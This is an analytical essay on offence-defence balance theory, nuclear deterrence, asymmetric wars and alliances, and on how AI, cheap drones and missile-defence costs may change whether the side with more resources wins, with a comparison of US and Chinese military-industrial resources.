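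Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the offence-defence balance was too vague to be useful. Scholars had used the term to mean the ease of taking territory, the features of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needs or the benefit of striking first. These can conflict. In 1914 machine guns and barbed wire meant that attackers suffered heavy losses, which favoured defence, but planners in several countries believed that whoever mobilised first would have a large advantage.

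Many theorists have tried to judge the balance between attack and defence from weapons alone, arguing that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Biddle objected in 2001 that the outcome depends more on how armies use their weapons. Blagden reports in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) that Biddle also criticised the ratio of costs as impossible to measure, and preferred results that analysts can count, such as casualties or territory taken. Bressler and colleagues add that Biddle applied the balance to military operations and favoured defence in depth, in which the defender may give up ground and then counterattack with its reserves. Glaser and Kaufmann had wanted to apply the balance to whole wars, assuming that both sides would use their forces well.

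If Biddle is right, the size advantage that the larger side needs to win depends partly on how skilfully its opponent defends, even when technology is equal.

Blagden describes the worry that adding skill, geography and politics to the definition turns the balance into a "kitchen-sink" of variables that can explain any result after the fact. Other critics argue that a state can easily use a defensive weapon in an attack, so others can infer little about its intentions from its weapons.

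Blagden accepts that the balance is a poor guide to intentions and doesn't cause wars by itself. He argues that it helps determine whether a state that already wants to attack thinks it can succeed at an acceptable cost. He also shows that theorists who dismiss the balance use it in other forms, such as their argument that oceans stop even the strongest states from dominating distant regions. On this view, military capability depends on both resources and how technology works in a particular place. This is close to the premise that the larger side's margin must outweigh the disadvantages of attacking and of fighting far away.

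Two rivals may also have more than one offence-defence balance between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, defined for a particular aim, type of fighting and set of opponents. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, for example, both sides' large land offensives have stalled against prepared defences, but at sea Ukraine has used missiles and naval drones to sink several warships and push Russia's much larger fleet out of the western Black Sea.

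*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes further and questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to help defenders either way. This may be reasonable advice for people who write security software, but a government deciding whether it can hold a border still needs to estimate which side has the advantage there.

Such an estimate is hard to make before a war. Russia's advantage of about 1.6 to one in military resources in 2025 was too small to overcome Ukraine's defences, but we know this only from the result. Bressler and colleagues list attackers who expected a quick victory but fought for years instead, including Japan in Korea in 1592 and in China in 1937. They all underestimated the force they would need.

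## How a weaker state can deter or outlast a stronger one

An attacker strong enough to break through may still not get what it wants, because beating an army doesn't always settle a war. The weaker state may be able to retaliate, outlast its enemy or find allies.

### Why a small arsenal can be enough

Suppose a large state has 2,000 nuclear weapons, and a small state with a tenth of its wealth has 200. The large state attacks without warning and destroys 95 percent of the small state's weapons. The small state fires the remaining ten. The large state's missile defences stop half of them, and the other five each destroy a city. The large state has defeated its enemy but lost millions of people, and few gains are worth that. A government that can foresee this has good reason not to attack.

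If the small state had started with 2,000 weapons, 50 would have got through. That is ten times as many, but it would hardly matter to a government that the loss of five cities was already enough to deter. Beyond a certain level, extra damage adds little to deterrence, so the small state doesn't need to match the large one. The number of weapons that get through is

*W* × *s* × *p*,

where *W* is the size of the arsenal, *s* the share that survives the first strike and *p* the share of those that gets past the defences. The large state's wealth protects it only if it can use it to lower *s* or *p*.

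The large state would have to make each weapon's chance of getting through extremely small. If each of the small state's 200 weapons had a 1 percent chance, there would still be an 87 percent chance that at least one got through. For a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the large state would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.95 percent. This assumes that the weapons survive or fail independently, which isn't true of warheads on the same submarine. But Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two specialists in technology and security, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If the small state has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one survives.

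A state has a secure second strike if its arsenal can still do unacceptable damage after any attack. Winter-Levy argues that when both sides in a dispute have one, the outcome depends less on wealth and weapons than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, by Winter-Levy's figure, but there are limits to what the United States can force Russia to do.

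Deterrence works best when a state's survival is at stake. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a nuclear threat is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate in kind. A small state probably wouldn't invite its own destruction over a few border villages, so a larger one might take its territory in slices, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Retaliating after total defeat may also seem pointless, since it wouldn't bring anyone back. Nuclear states have tried to make the threat of such retaliation believable anyway. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

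### Could a larger state buy its way out?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If so, a rich enough state could do it by buying satellites to search for missile trucks, underwater drones to follow every submarine, accurate missiles to hit silos, and interceptors to stop any remaining missiles.

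Whether a state can afford this depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount it must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. Suppose it takes $10 to cancel $1 of missiles, and the small state spends 1 percent of its output on them. A rival with three times the small state's output would have to spend 3.3 percent of its own output to keep up, while one with 20 times the output would have to spend only 0.5 percent. So a large enough advantage in resources could defeat a nuclear deterrent even if cancelling missiles costs much more than building them.

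Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI will make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop, because most of the cost of missiles and satellites is the work of engineers, lawyers and managers, which AI could do. An interceptor might then cost $100,000 while an enemy's missile still cost $1 million. This assumes the defender has a lead in AI. If both sides had the same AI, missiles and decoys would get cheaper too, and the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost might not change much.

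Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine as a decoy. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale is more optimistic about finding them, and suggests using satellites with lasers that could detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but it could never count on sinking them all.

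Missile trucks are probably more vulnerable, because AI is well suited to searching huge numbers of satellite images. Lalwani replies that crews can use cheap countermeasures, such as dummy trucks and netting over roads. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On* treats Israel's attacks on Iranian missiles and Ukraine's on Russian bombers as a warning to nuclear states, and judges that China's forces are much more vulnerable than its number of warheads suggests. But despite Israel's attacks, Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during the June 2025 war. An attacker can tolerate such retaliation if the warheads are conventional, but not if they are nuclear.

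The attacker also can't rehearse. It has to find every submarine and truck at the same moment, and it can't test its cyberattacks on the real command network without appearing to start a war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a state with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but couldn't be certain enough of success to justify the risk. An attacker with no technological lead should be even less certain.

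### The price of missile defence

The estimated cost of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States, shows how much the cost of missiles relative to defences favours the weaker side today. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting Trump's stated aims would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that about $720 billion of this would pay for 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors, enough to engage ten long-range missiles launched at almost the same time.

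That is $72 billion for each enemy missile. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that its new Sentinel missiles would cost about $141 billion for a deployed force of 400, or roughly $350 million each with their silos. Even if the attacker paid that very high price for each missile, the defender would spend about 200 times as much.

Interceptors based on satellites have to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, and at any moment most of the satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models a fast-burning North Korean missile whose engines run for 100 seconds. If the defender takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and respond, an interceptor flying at 4 km a second can reach a target up to 280 km away. Keeping one interceptor that close at all times takes about 1,400 satellites, so the defender needs more than 5,000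 to counter a base with four launchers. Each missile North Korea added at the base would require another 1,400, and the defender would have to replace a fifth of them every year.

China's missiles probably burn for longer, about 190 seconds, so an interceptor could come from 640 km away and the defender would need only about 250 satellites for each missile. But China's densest field has 110 silos, so the defender would need around 27,000 satellites in total. China could also switch to faster-burning missiles or shoot the satellites down. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore study estimated a cost ratio of about 40 to 1 in favour of small anti-satellite weapons against undefended interceptors.

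A defence that lets more warheads through can be much cheaper. Stein and colleagues estimate that satellites to defend against 34 of Russia's new Sarmat missiles would cost only about $4 billion up front, if the defender accepted hitting each missile after it had released most of its warheads. This might reduce the damage, but it wouldn't make an attack on Russia safe.

Without the space-based interceptors, the Congressional Budget Office's estimate falls to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects it to cost far less than $1.2 trillion and has said he won't put the space-based interceptors into production if they aren't affordable. But he also told Congress that using a limited supply of expensive interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons was "an economically untenable proposition in the long term", according to The Cipher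 Brief.

All these prices could change before technology saturates. If submarines became easy to detect, a small state might lose its deterrent whatever missile defence cost. If they stayed hard to detect, a state that could afford a few of them would be safe from conquest by a much larger one. Resources would then matter mainly in determining which states could afford that minimum.

### Wanting it more

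Some weaker states without nuclear weapons have also defeated much stronger ones. France controlled Indochina for more than 60 years with a local army of about 15,000, then lost it in 1954 with nearly 200,000 soldiers there. The United States later sent 500,000 soldiers to Vietnam and also had to withdraw. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explains these defeats by what each side had at stake. The Vietnamese were fighting an occupier and could not give up without losing everything. They could not invade France or the United States, so the war was optional for those countries.

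A government fighting an optional war has to compete for money and soldiers with everything else its people want. At its peak, the American force in Vietnam was less than a quarter of one percent of the American population. Sending more soldiers meant higher taxes, more conscription and more opposition at home, but a smaller force was spread too thinly to control the country. The weaker side therefore needed only to survive and keep inflicting losses, not to destroy the American army.

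Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, doubts that weaker states always care more. For example, Britain fought hard against two small Boer republics in South Africa because it had convinced itself that its whole empire depended on defeating them. He also found that weaker sides had won more often over time, which Mack's theory can't easily explain if the gap in power stayed the same.

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war or the bombing of civilians, aims mainly to break the enemy's will. The stronger side should win quickly if both choose the same approach, but if they choose different ones, the weaker side can avoid the enemy's strength and drag the war out. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the strategies matched and 4.9 years when they didn't.

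In the data for 1800 to 1998, the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of very unequal wars. The French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the results from Arreguín-Toft's later book, which extends the data to 2003 and gives the number of wars of each kind:

| Strategies | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 151 | 77% | 23% |
| Mismatched | 22 | 36% | 64% |

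The difference is large, but the second row covers only 22 wars. The weaker side won 14 of those and 35 of the wars with matched strategies, so about 70 percent of its victories came in wars that the theory expected it to lose.

The 2001 article also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and its measure makes many of the wars look more unequal than they were. It multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then requires the stronger side's product to be at least ten times the weaker's. A state with 3.2 times as many people and soldiers as its opponent would meet that threshold.

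These findings are strong evidence against the claim that the side with more resources always wins, but they are much weaker evidence about wars in which both sides are fighting to survive. Mack makes this point himself. When defeat would end either state, the smaller side loses the advantage of caring more about the outcome. Neither side has to be persuaded to mobilise, and people object less to brutal methods. Britain suspended elections during the Second World War, and the bombing of Dresden caused little outrage there at the time.

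A weaker state may also lose the option of guerrilla war, which depends on some restraint by the enemy. Russia fought the Murids of the Caucasus for decades because they could disappear into the beech forests of Chechnya. Resistance collapsed in 1859, soon after the Russians cut down the forests and brought up heavy artillery. In South Africa, the British won the war after putting Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

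Resolve therefore protects a weaker state best when its enemy can survive losing. Russia's war against Ukraine is closer to this case than to one where both sides are fighting for survival, since Russia has kept most of its economy out of the war. But a strong state that feared a rival's future weapons might come to see even a distant war as a matter of survival.

### Whose resources count

A weaker state can make up for its size by finding allies. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to side against the strongest power, because it threatens them all. Stephen Walt amended this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states combine against whichever power seems most threatening. That depends on the power's strength, but also on how close it is, how well it can attack and what it seems to want. This explains why western Europe joined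 the United States against the Soviet Union, although the United States was richer.

Suppose the strongest state has 40 units of resources and three others have 20 each. Each of the three has half as much as the strongest state, but together they have 60 units against its 40. If one stays out, the two sides are equal. If the strongest state has more than half of all resources, it has more than all the other states combined.

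A coalition may never form if states are tempted to leave the fighting to others. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, and he beat Prussia the next year. The three did not all fight him together until 1813, when they won at Leipzig. Qin's rivals in ancient China never stayed united for long. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency for states to balance against the strongest.

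The larger coalition won at Leipzig, which is consistent with the claim that the side with more resources wins. But a government can't be sure beforehand whose resources will count, as the Gulf states' loans to Iraq showed, and the stronger it looks, the more states may join its enemy. Allies don't fully explain weaker states' victories, though. Arreguín-Toft found that, among weaker sides without outside support, those whose strategy didn't match their opponent's were still three times as likely to win as those whose strategy did.

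### Threatening to sabotage AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply deterrence to the race for superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that every state should hold back because it knows this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

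*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. In principle this favours the weaker side. Wrecking a data centre costs much less than building one, so a state that could never win the race might still be able to stop others from winning it.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that states would believe the threat. Each would have to be confident that its rivals took superintelligence seriously, would notice an attempt to build it and would risk a war to prevent it. Superintelligence has no clear threshold, so a government could easily convince itself that a rival's latest model wasn't the dangerous one. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would use enough force to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

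History offers some support for both views. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. No state has launched a comparable attack on a nuclear power's most important laboratories, and the leading AI powers, the United States and China, each have a secure nuclear arsenal or are trying to build one.

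Mowshowitz thinks limited sabotage may cause only a few months' delay, and expects it to get harder as companies improve their security and AI takes over more of the work from people who could be bribed or threatened. Missile strikes would do more damage but could start a full-scale war. To limit that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on which projects are acceptable, build data centres far from cities and use AI to help with inspections. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps would improve the odds, but points out that a state that cheated successfully would gain an enormous amount.

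Resources also help a state resist sabotage. If a rival can destroy five data centres before its target hides or protects the rest, a country with six loses most of its computing power, while a country with 100 loses a twentieth. The threat of sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. Once technology had saturated and every side had the same AI, there would be no breakthrough left to prevent, so a weaker state would have to threaten the power plants, factories and data centres that gave its rival the advantage.

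## What counts as scale for states armed with AI

To judge whether it has more resources than its rival, a government first has to decide which resources to count. In the world wars, governments could count people, steel and coal. For armies that rely on AI, they might count drones, chips, electricity or the minerals used in electric motors, and the United States and China lead in different ones.

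For about fifty years the United States has preferred a few excellent weapons to many ordinary ones. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, trace this preference to the late 1970s, when American planners wanted accurate, expensive weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces in Europe. In their data on eight technologies, from satellites to submarines, the United States has been well ahead in precision weapons since at least the late 1980s.

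Some analysts think cheap drones are ending the advantage of having more resources. Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for uncrewed weapons that are accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers. Accurate weapons became cheap mainly because their components did. A satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980, according to *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025). When only rich countries could make accurate weapons, poorer ones could not compete by making more of them. Now poorer countries can make them in large numbers, but so can a rich country with more factories.

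### Robots and the weight of numbers

The most detailed argument that AI favours larger forces over more advanced ones comes from a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, 300 advanced robotic fighter aircraft meet 950 simpler ones, and each advanced aircraft is nine times as lethal as a simple one. Under Lanchester's square law, the advanced force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the simple one has 950² = 902,500. The simple force wins, with about 300 aircraft left.

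The factor of nine comes from the Second World War. Burdette and colleagues estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to match the jets, and the Americans flew over 15 times as many sorties. They suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality a side can have over a capable rival.

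The Me 262 is weak evidence for the square law, because a fifteen-to-one advantage in numbers would have beaten the jet's ninefold advantage under the linear law too. Germany was also short of fuel and trained pilots by then, and Allied pilots often caught the jets while they were landing. The case fits the claim that the side with more resources wins, but the Allies' resources did more than put extra fighters in the air.

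AI makes it cheaper to build a large force. A robotic fighter has no cockpit or ejection seat, and its owner can store it for years without paying a pilot to practise. Burdette and colleagues estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 crewed jets, so a state could have the larger force and still spend less.

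Whether the cheap aircraft are the better buy depends on which law applies. Under the linear law, an aircraft that costs *k* times as much as a cheap one is worth buying only if it is more than *k* times as lethal. Under the square law, it must be more than *k*² times as lethal. For *k* = 4.7, those thresholds are 4.7 and about 22, so an aircraft that is nine times as lethal is worth buying only under the linear law.

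Chinese military writers have made the same argument about drones. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises an article that applies the square law to drone swarms, published on 17 March 2026 in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces. The article argues that intelligent networks let drones make full use of their numbers, so large swarms of cheap ones could replace some expensive precision weapons. It adds that this works only if a country can keep costs down, produce in bulk and keep supplying the units at the front.

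The radio links between the drones may be the weakest point. The square law assumes that every unit can join the fight at once. If the 300 advanced fighters jam those links and meet the 950 simple ones as two separate groups of 475, they beat both and have 200 aircraft left. RAND's simple force was only just strong enough to win, so it could lose if its drones stopped coordinating.

Another reason many cheap drones fit the square law badly is that they explode on their targets, so each attacks only once. In Lanchester's equations, a unit that survives keeps firing, which is why an early advantage in numbers grows. If one drone in ten destroys a target, 1,000 drones destroy 100 targets and 2,000 destroy 200, so their value rises in proportion to their number, as it would for shells. More drones still help, but much of the case for accepting worse drones in order to have more of them disappears.

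### When the interceptors run out

Wayne Hughes, a captain in the US Navy, wrote the salvo equations that analysts use for missiles and attack drones. Suppose *A* ships fire at *B* ships. Each attacking ship fires *f* accurate missiles, each defending ship stops *z* of them, and it takes *x* hits to put a ship out of action. The defending fleet then loses

(*fA* − *zB*) / *x*

ships. It can't lose fewer than zero or more than it has. If both fleets fire at the same moment, a matching formula gives the attackers' losses.

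Two hypothetical fleets each have ten ships, all identical. In each exchange, a ship can fire six missiles and stop six, and it sinks after two hits. The first fleet carries enough missiles and interceptors for three exchanges, and the second carries enough for two. In each of the first two exchanges, both fleets fire 60 missiles and stop all 60 fired at them. The second fleet then has no missiles or interceptors left. The first fleet fires another 60 missiles, three times as many as it needs, and sinks all ten ships without losing any of its own.

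A 50 percent lead in ammunition has turned a draw into a complete victory. Under Lanchester's square law, a force with 50 percent more units than its opponent would win but lose about a quarter of its own. Extra resources can therefore help equally good fleets with strong defences even more under the salvo equations than under Lanchester's, although the two sides would look perfectly matched in the first two exchanges.

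Weak defences have the opposite effect. If each ship could stop only one missile, a fleet of five that found a fleet of ten first would fire 30 missiles, of which 20 would get through and sink all ten. The larger fleet would lose despite having the same missiles, because the smaller one saw its enemy sooner. Davis recounts that Hughes expected to show that navies should concentrate on fewer, more capable ships, but found that a weaker, well-dispersed force could destroy a stronger one. Hughes's advice was to "fire effectively first". The larger fleet can protect itself by spreading out so that no single salvo can reach all its ships.

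Davis applies this to land war. An army still has to gather troops to take a position, but a crowd of troops attracts drones long before it gets there. One drone operator can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank is close enough to shoot back. Armies therefore have to stay dispersed, suppress the enemy's drones, come together briefly to attack, and scatter again. This reduces the share of its force that a large army can use at any one place, and that share helps determine whether its margin is big enough.

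Analysts disagree about how long this will last. Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, compares it with 1914, when European armies ready to march were digging trenches within months. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that swarms could make attacking possible again if commanders have a clear plan for using them. If Jensen is right, a state with more drones could use them to clear a path for its troops as well as to hold a line. But Ukraine and Russia have both built enormous numbers of drones, and neither has managed a lasting breakthrough with them.

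### What drones and interceptors cost

Ukraine could make about four million drones a year by the end of 2024, although it had only the world's 57th-largest economy. One Ukrainian company was making more than 30,000 a month, Davis reports, when the whole United States was making 50,000 heavy artillery shells. For the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, an army could buy more than 130 small drones that an operator steers through a camera. Even if only one in ten hit its target, the army would get 13 hits. This comparison somewhat overstates the drones' advantage, because they carry smaller warheads and may need several hits to destroy a tank.

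Counts of drones can mislead in other ways. Horowitz and Schwartz compare Ukraine's four million drones with the roughly 300,000 military aircraft the United States built during the Second World War, but many of the drones weigh a few kilograms and fly once. They also cite a report that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. That looks far too low for a country able to make more than 300,000 a month, unless most of its capacity was idle or the count left out drones that exploded as intended.

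The larger, Iranian-designed drones that Russia has fired at Ukraine by the thousand cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Horowitz and Schwartz think they are worth using even if only 10 or 20 percent get through. At $30,000 per drone and a success rate of one in ten, each hit costs the attacker $300,000. If the defender stops the other nine with a $1 million missile each, it spends $9 million.

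That thirty-to-one ratio is less alarming for a country as rich as the United States, whose economy is more than sixty times the size of Iran's. But it can't buy interceptors that nobody has made yet, and its magazine, in Hughes's terms, was small during the twelve-day war of June 2025. American forces reportedly fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors at Iranian missiles, about a quarter of their stock. Each costs around $13 million, and the Pentagon expected to receive only about a dozen new ones that year.

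Ukraine has found a cheaper answer to the drones. By early 2026 it was making more than a thousand small interceptor drones a day, which ram the attackers or explode beside them. They cost a few thousand dollars each, so even three of them cost less than the $30,000 drone they bring down. But these interceptors are too slow to catch a ballistic missile, so Ukraine depends on Patriot interceptors for that. Lockheed Martin delivered only about 600 of the newest kind in 2025 to all the countries that use them combined, at roughly $4 million each.

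The war that began in 2026 between Iran and the United States and Israel is a harder test of the claim that the side with more resources wins. The Americans had the larger economy and the better AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with help from AI. In April Iran was charging ships a toll to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which a defeated country could hardly have done. McCauley thinks Iran's response to the attacks, along with the war in Ukraine, probably influenced the Chinese article on swarms. But the United States fought from the air and at long range, using a small part of its resources, so Iran's endurance is weak evidence about a war in which both sides commit everything.

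More than twenty years ago the military historian Martin van Creveld argued that precise weapons and surveillance were turning large formations into targets. An essay from the Hoover Institution replies that cheap precise weapons have spread mass across the battlefield rather than made it obsolete. More than 90 countries now operate drones. The essay says an advantage in numbers now depends on how fast a country can replace its weapons and modify them when the enemy adapts, so a factory that can change a weapon's design in a week may be more useful than a bigger one that can't. It also agrees with the military analyst Michael Kofman that drones shape how armies fight but don't win wars alone, and that manpower and industry still decide the outcome.

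People may remain a scarce resource for longer than drone enthusiasts expect. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries put too much faith in unmanned systems and too little in large numbers of troops, and that wars between machines would be easier to start and harder to finish.

### The United States and China

The United States is far ahead of China in AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count. On most other measures that could matter in a long war, China is ahead:

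| Resource | United States | China | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% of the world's | about 10% | United States, by about 7 times |
| Electricity used, 2025 | about 4,200 TWh | about 10,400 TWh | China, by 2.5 times |
| Manufacturing output, 2024 | about $2.9 trillion | about $4.7 trillion | China, by 1.6 times |
| Steel, 2025 | 82 million tonnes | 961 million tonnes | China, by 12 times |
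| Rare earths mined, 2024 | 45,000 tonnes | 270,000 tonnes | China, by 6 times |

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, including those of drones and missiles. China leads the world in mining them and has an even larger lead in refining, with about 90 percent of the world's supply. One Chinese company, DJI, sells most of the world's commercial drones.

Adding these numbers up would be a mistake, because the resources can't easily replace one another. Suppose each drone needs one chip and one set of magnets. A state with 10 million chips and 1 million sets of magnets can build 1 million drones. A state with 3 million of each can build 3 million, although it has fewer parts in total. The scarcest component limits production, and a government may not know which component that is until its rival stops selling it.

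The scarce component also differs between weapons. The chips in a small drone are cheap and ordinary. Davis estimates that a drone could carry an Nvidia H100 AI processor with a spare battery, about 1.5 kilograms in all, but would have power for only about ten seconds of computing. Most drones that use AI therefore send the work to a computer on the ground. Motors and batteries matter more than advanced chips for building millions of drones, and China has the advantage.

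Advanced chips matter more for planning, intelligence and research. Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* argues that the number of AI analysts an army can have will be proportional to its computing power. On that reasoning, the United States could have seven times as many as China. But seven times as many analysts wouldn't find seven times as many targets if they all looked at the same satellite images. Burdette and colleagues stress that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have.

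America's lead in computing also comes largely from chips it already owns. Most of the world's advanced AI chips still come from factories in Taiwan, less than 200 km from the Chinese coast. In the production model's terms, the United States has a large opening force, but a war with China would probably cut off much of its output. China can generate far more electricity than the United States, but it needs more chips to use it for AI. The United States could expect to keep its computing advantage in a short war, but in a long one each side's position would depend on how quickly it could build what it now buys abroad.

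Both governments are trying to make the other's shortages worse. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which let them use the chips without importing any. China has required licences for several rare earths since April 2025, and some foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

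The chip rule is meant to limit a rival's scale and does nothing to keep American ideas secret. It may have a real effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Going from a release every six months to one a year would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six, adding about three months to its lag. That delay could matter a great deal while AI is improving quickly, but would matter much less once AI stopped improving quickly. The rule also does not restrict China's drone factories.

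Some American analysts hope to use drones to make up for China's larger forces. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap, adaptable drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with more forces. This is plausible for a defender that only has to sink an invasion fleet, since a ship costs far more than the drones that could sink it. It makes less sense as a way to outproduce China, which makes most of the world's small drones.

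### Could AI make military skill easy to copy?

A country can't buy good sergeants the way it buys tanks, but AI might change this. Each new human pilot has to learn to fly well, whereas an air force can load improved software onto every drone it has. According to the PLA Daily article, drones also reduce the effect of fatigue and stress, but morale, command and training still matter.

The claim that the side with more resources wins would be considerably stronger if skill became easy to copy. If a state had twice its rival's resources but used them half as effectively, giving both sides the same software could turn an even match into a two-to-one advantage for the larger state. An advantage in skill like the one Israel is estimated to have had in 1967 and 1973, or Germany's smaller one in 1944, would disappear as soon as the other side had a good copy of the software.

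States may find it hard to stop rivals from copying their AI. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals don't need to break into American military systems, because many of these are built on AI models that anyone can use. A rival can ask such a model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Stealing a model could give a rival more than distillation does. Davis notes that DeepSeek's V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. China could not steal the experience of the engineers who built the F-22, but if an AI had learned to command an air campaign, a spy could take everything it had learned on such a card.

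However, an army's performance also depends on data from real fighting, which public models mostly lack. Ukrainian drones record video as they fly, and the Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Dmitriev expects an AI trained on two million hours of this footage to become "something supernatural". Russia has its own recordings, but a country at peace can't make any. This favours experience over size, at least at first. But a large state could try to compensate with simulations or an ally's data, and lessons about jamming in the Donbas may not transfer well to the Taiwan Strait.

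An army also has to connect AI to its weapons and change its own working practices. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* draws on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in the defence industry. It finds that AI already plays a growing part in intelligence and decision support but will probably spread more slowly to physical systems such as autonomous drones. NATO reached the easier stage, decision support, in August 2026, when it declared its Maven system fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Maven helps headquarters follow a battle and make decisions.

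Wealth may even make these changes harder. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that America's technology for military AI is good enough and that the problem is its institutions. Rivals with less money have had to choose whatever kills most effectively for its cost, while Western militaries have had enough money to avoid that choice. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* warns that a country that wins the AI race may gain no military benefit if it has no plan for turning its lead into victory. These are good reasons to expect unequal armies over the next decade, but weaker reasons to expect them indefinitely, because a slow bureaucracy can copy a successful rival if it has enough time.

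Differences in information would probably last longer. Two armies with identical AI could still fight very differently if one had better scouts. Burdette and colleagues think armies will keep the present system, in which senior commanders set goals and local ones decide how to reach them, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. Many people instead expect AI either to concentrate command in one brilliant machine or to hand it over to swarms that decide for themselves.

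The weaker side could also use AI to hide. Burdette and colleagues describe "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. If a state hides 100 missile launchers among 900 convincing decoys, an attacker that fires 200 missiles at random can expect to hit only 20 real launchers, and would need 1,000 missiles to be sure of hitting all 100. They add that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems that no known method can always solve quickly, however powerful the computer. But this limit applies to the hardest cases, and an attacker may need only a good guess. A richer attacker can also buy more missiles and decoys, but the weaker state gains if a decoy costs much less than the missile fired at it.

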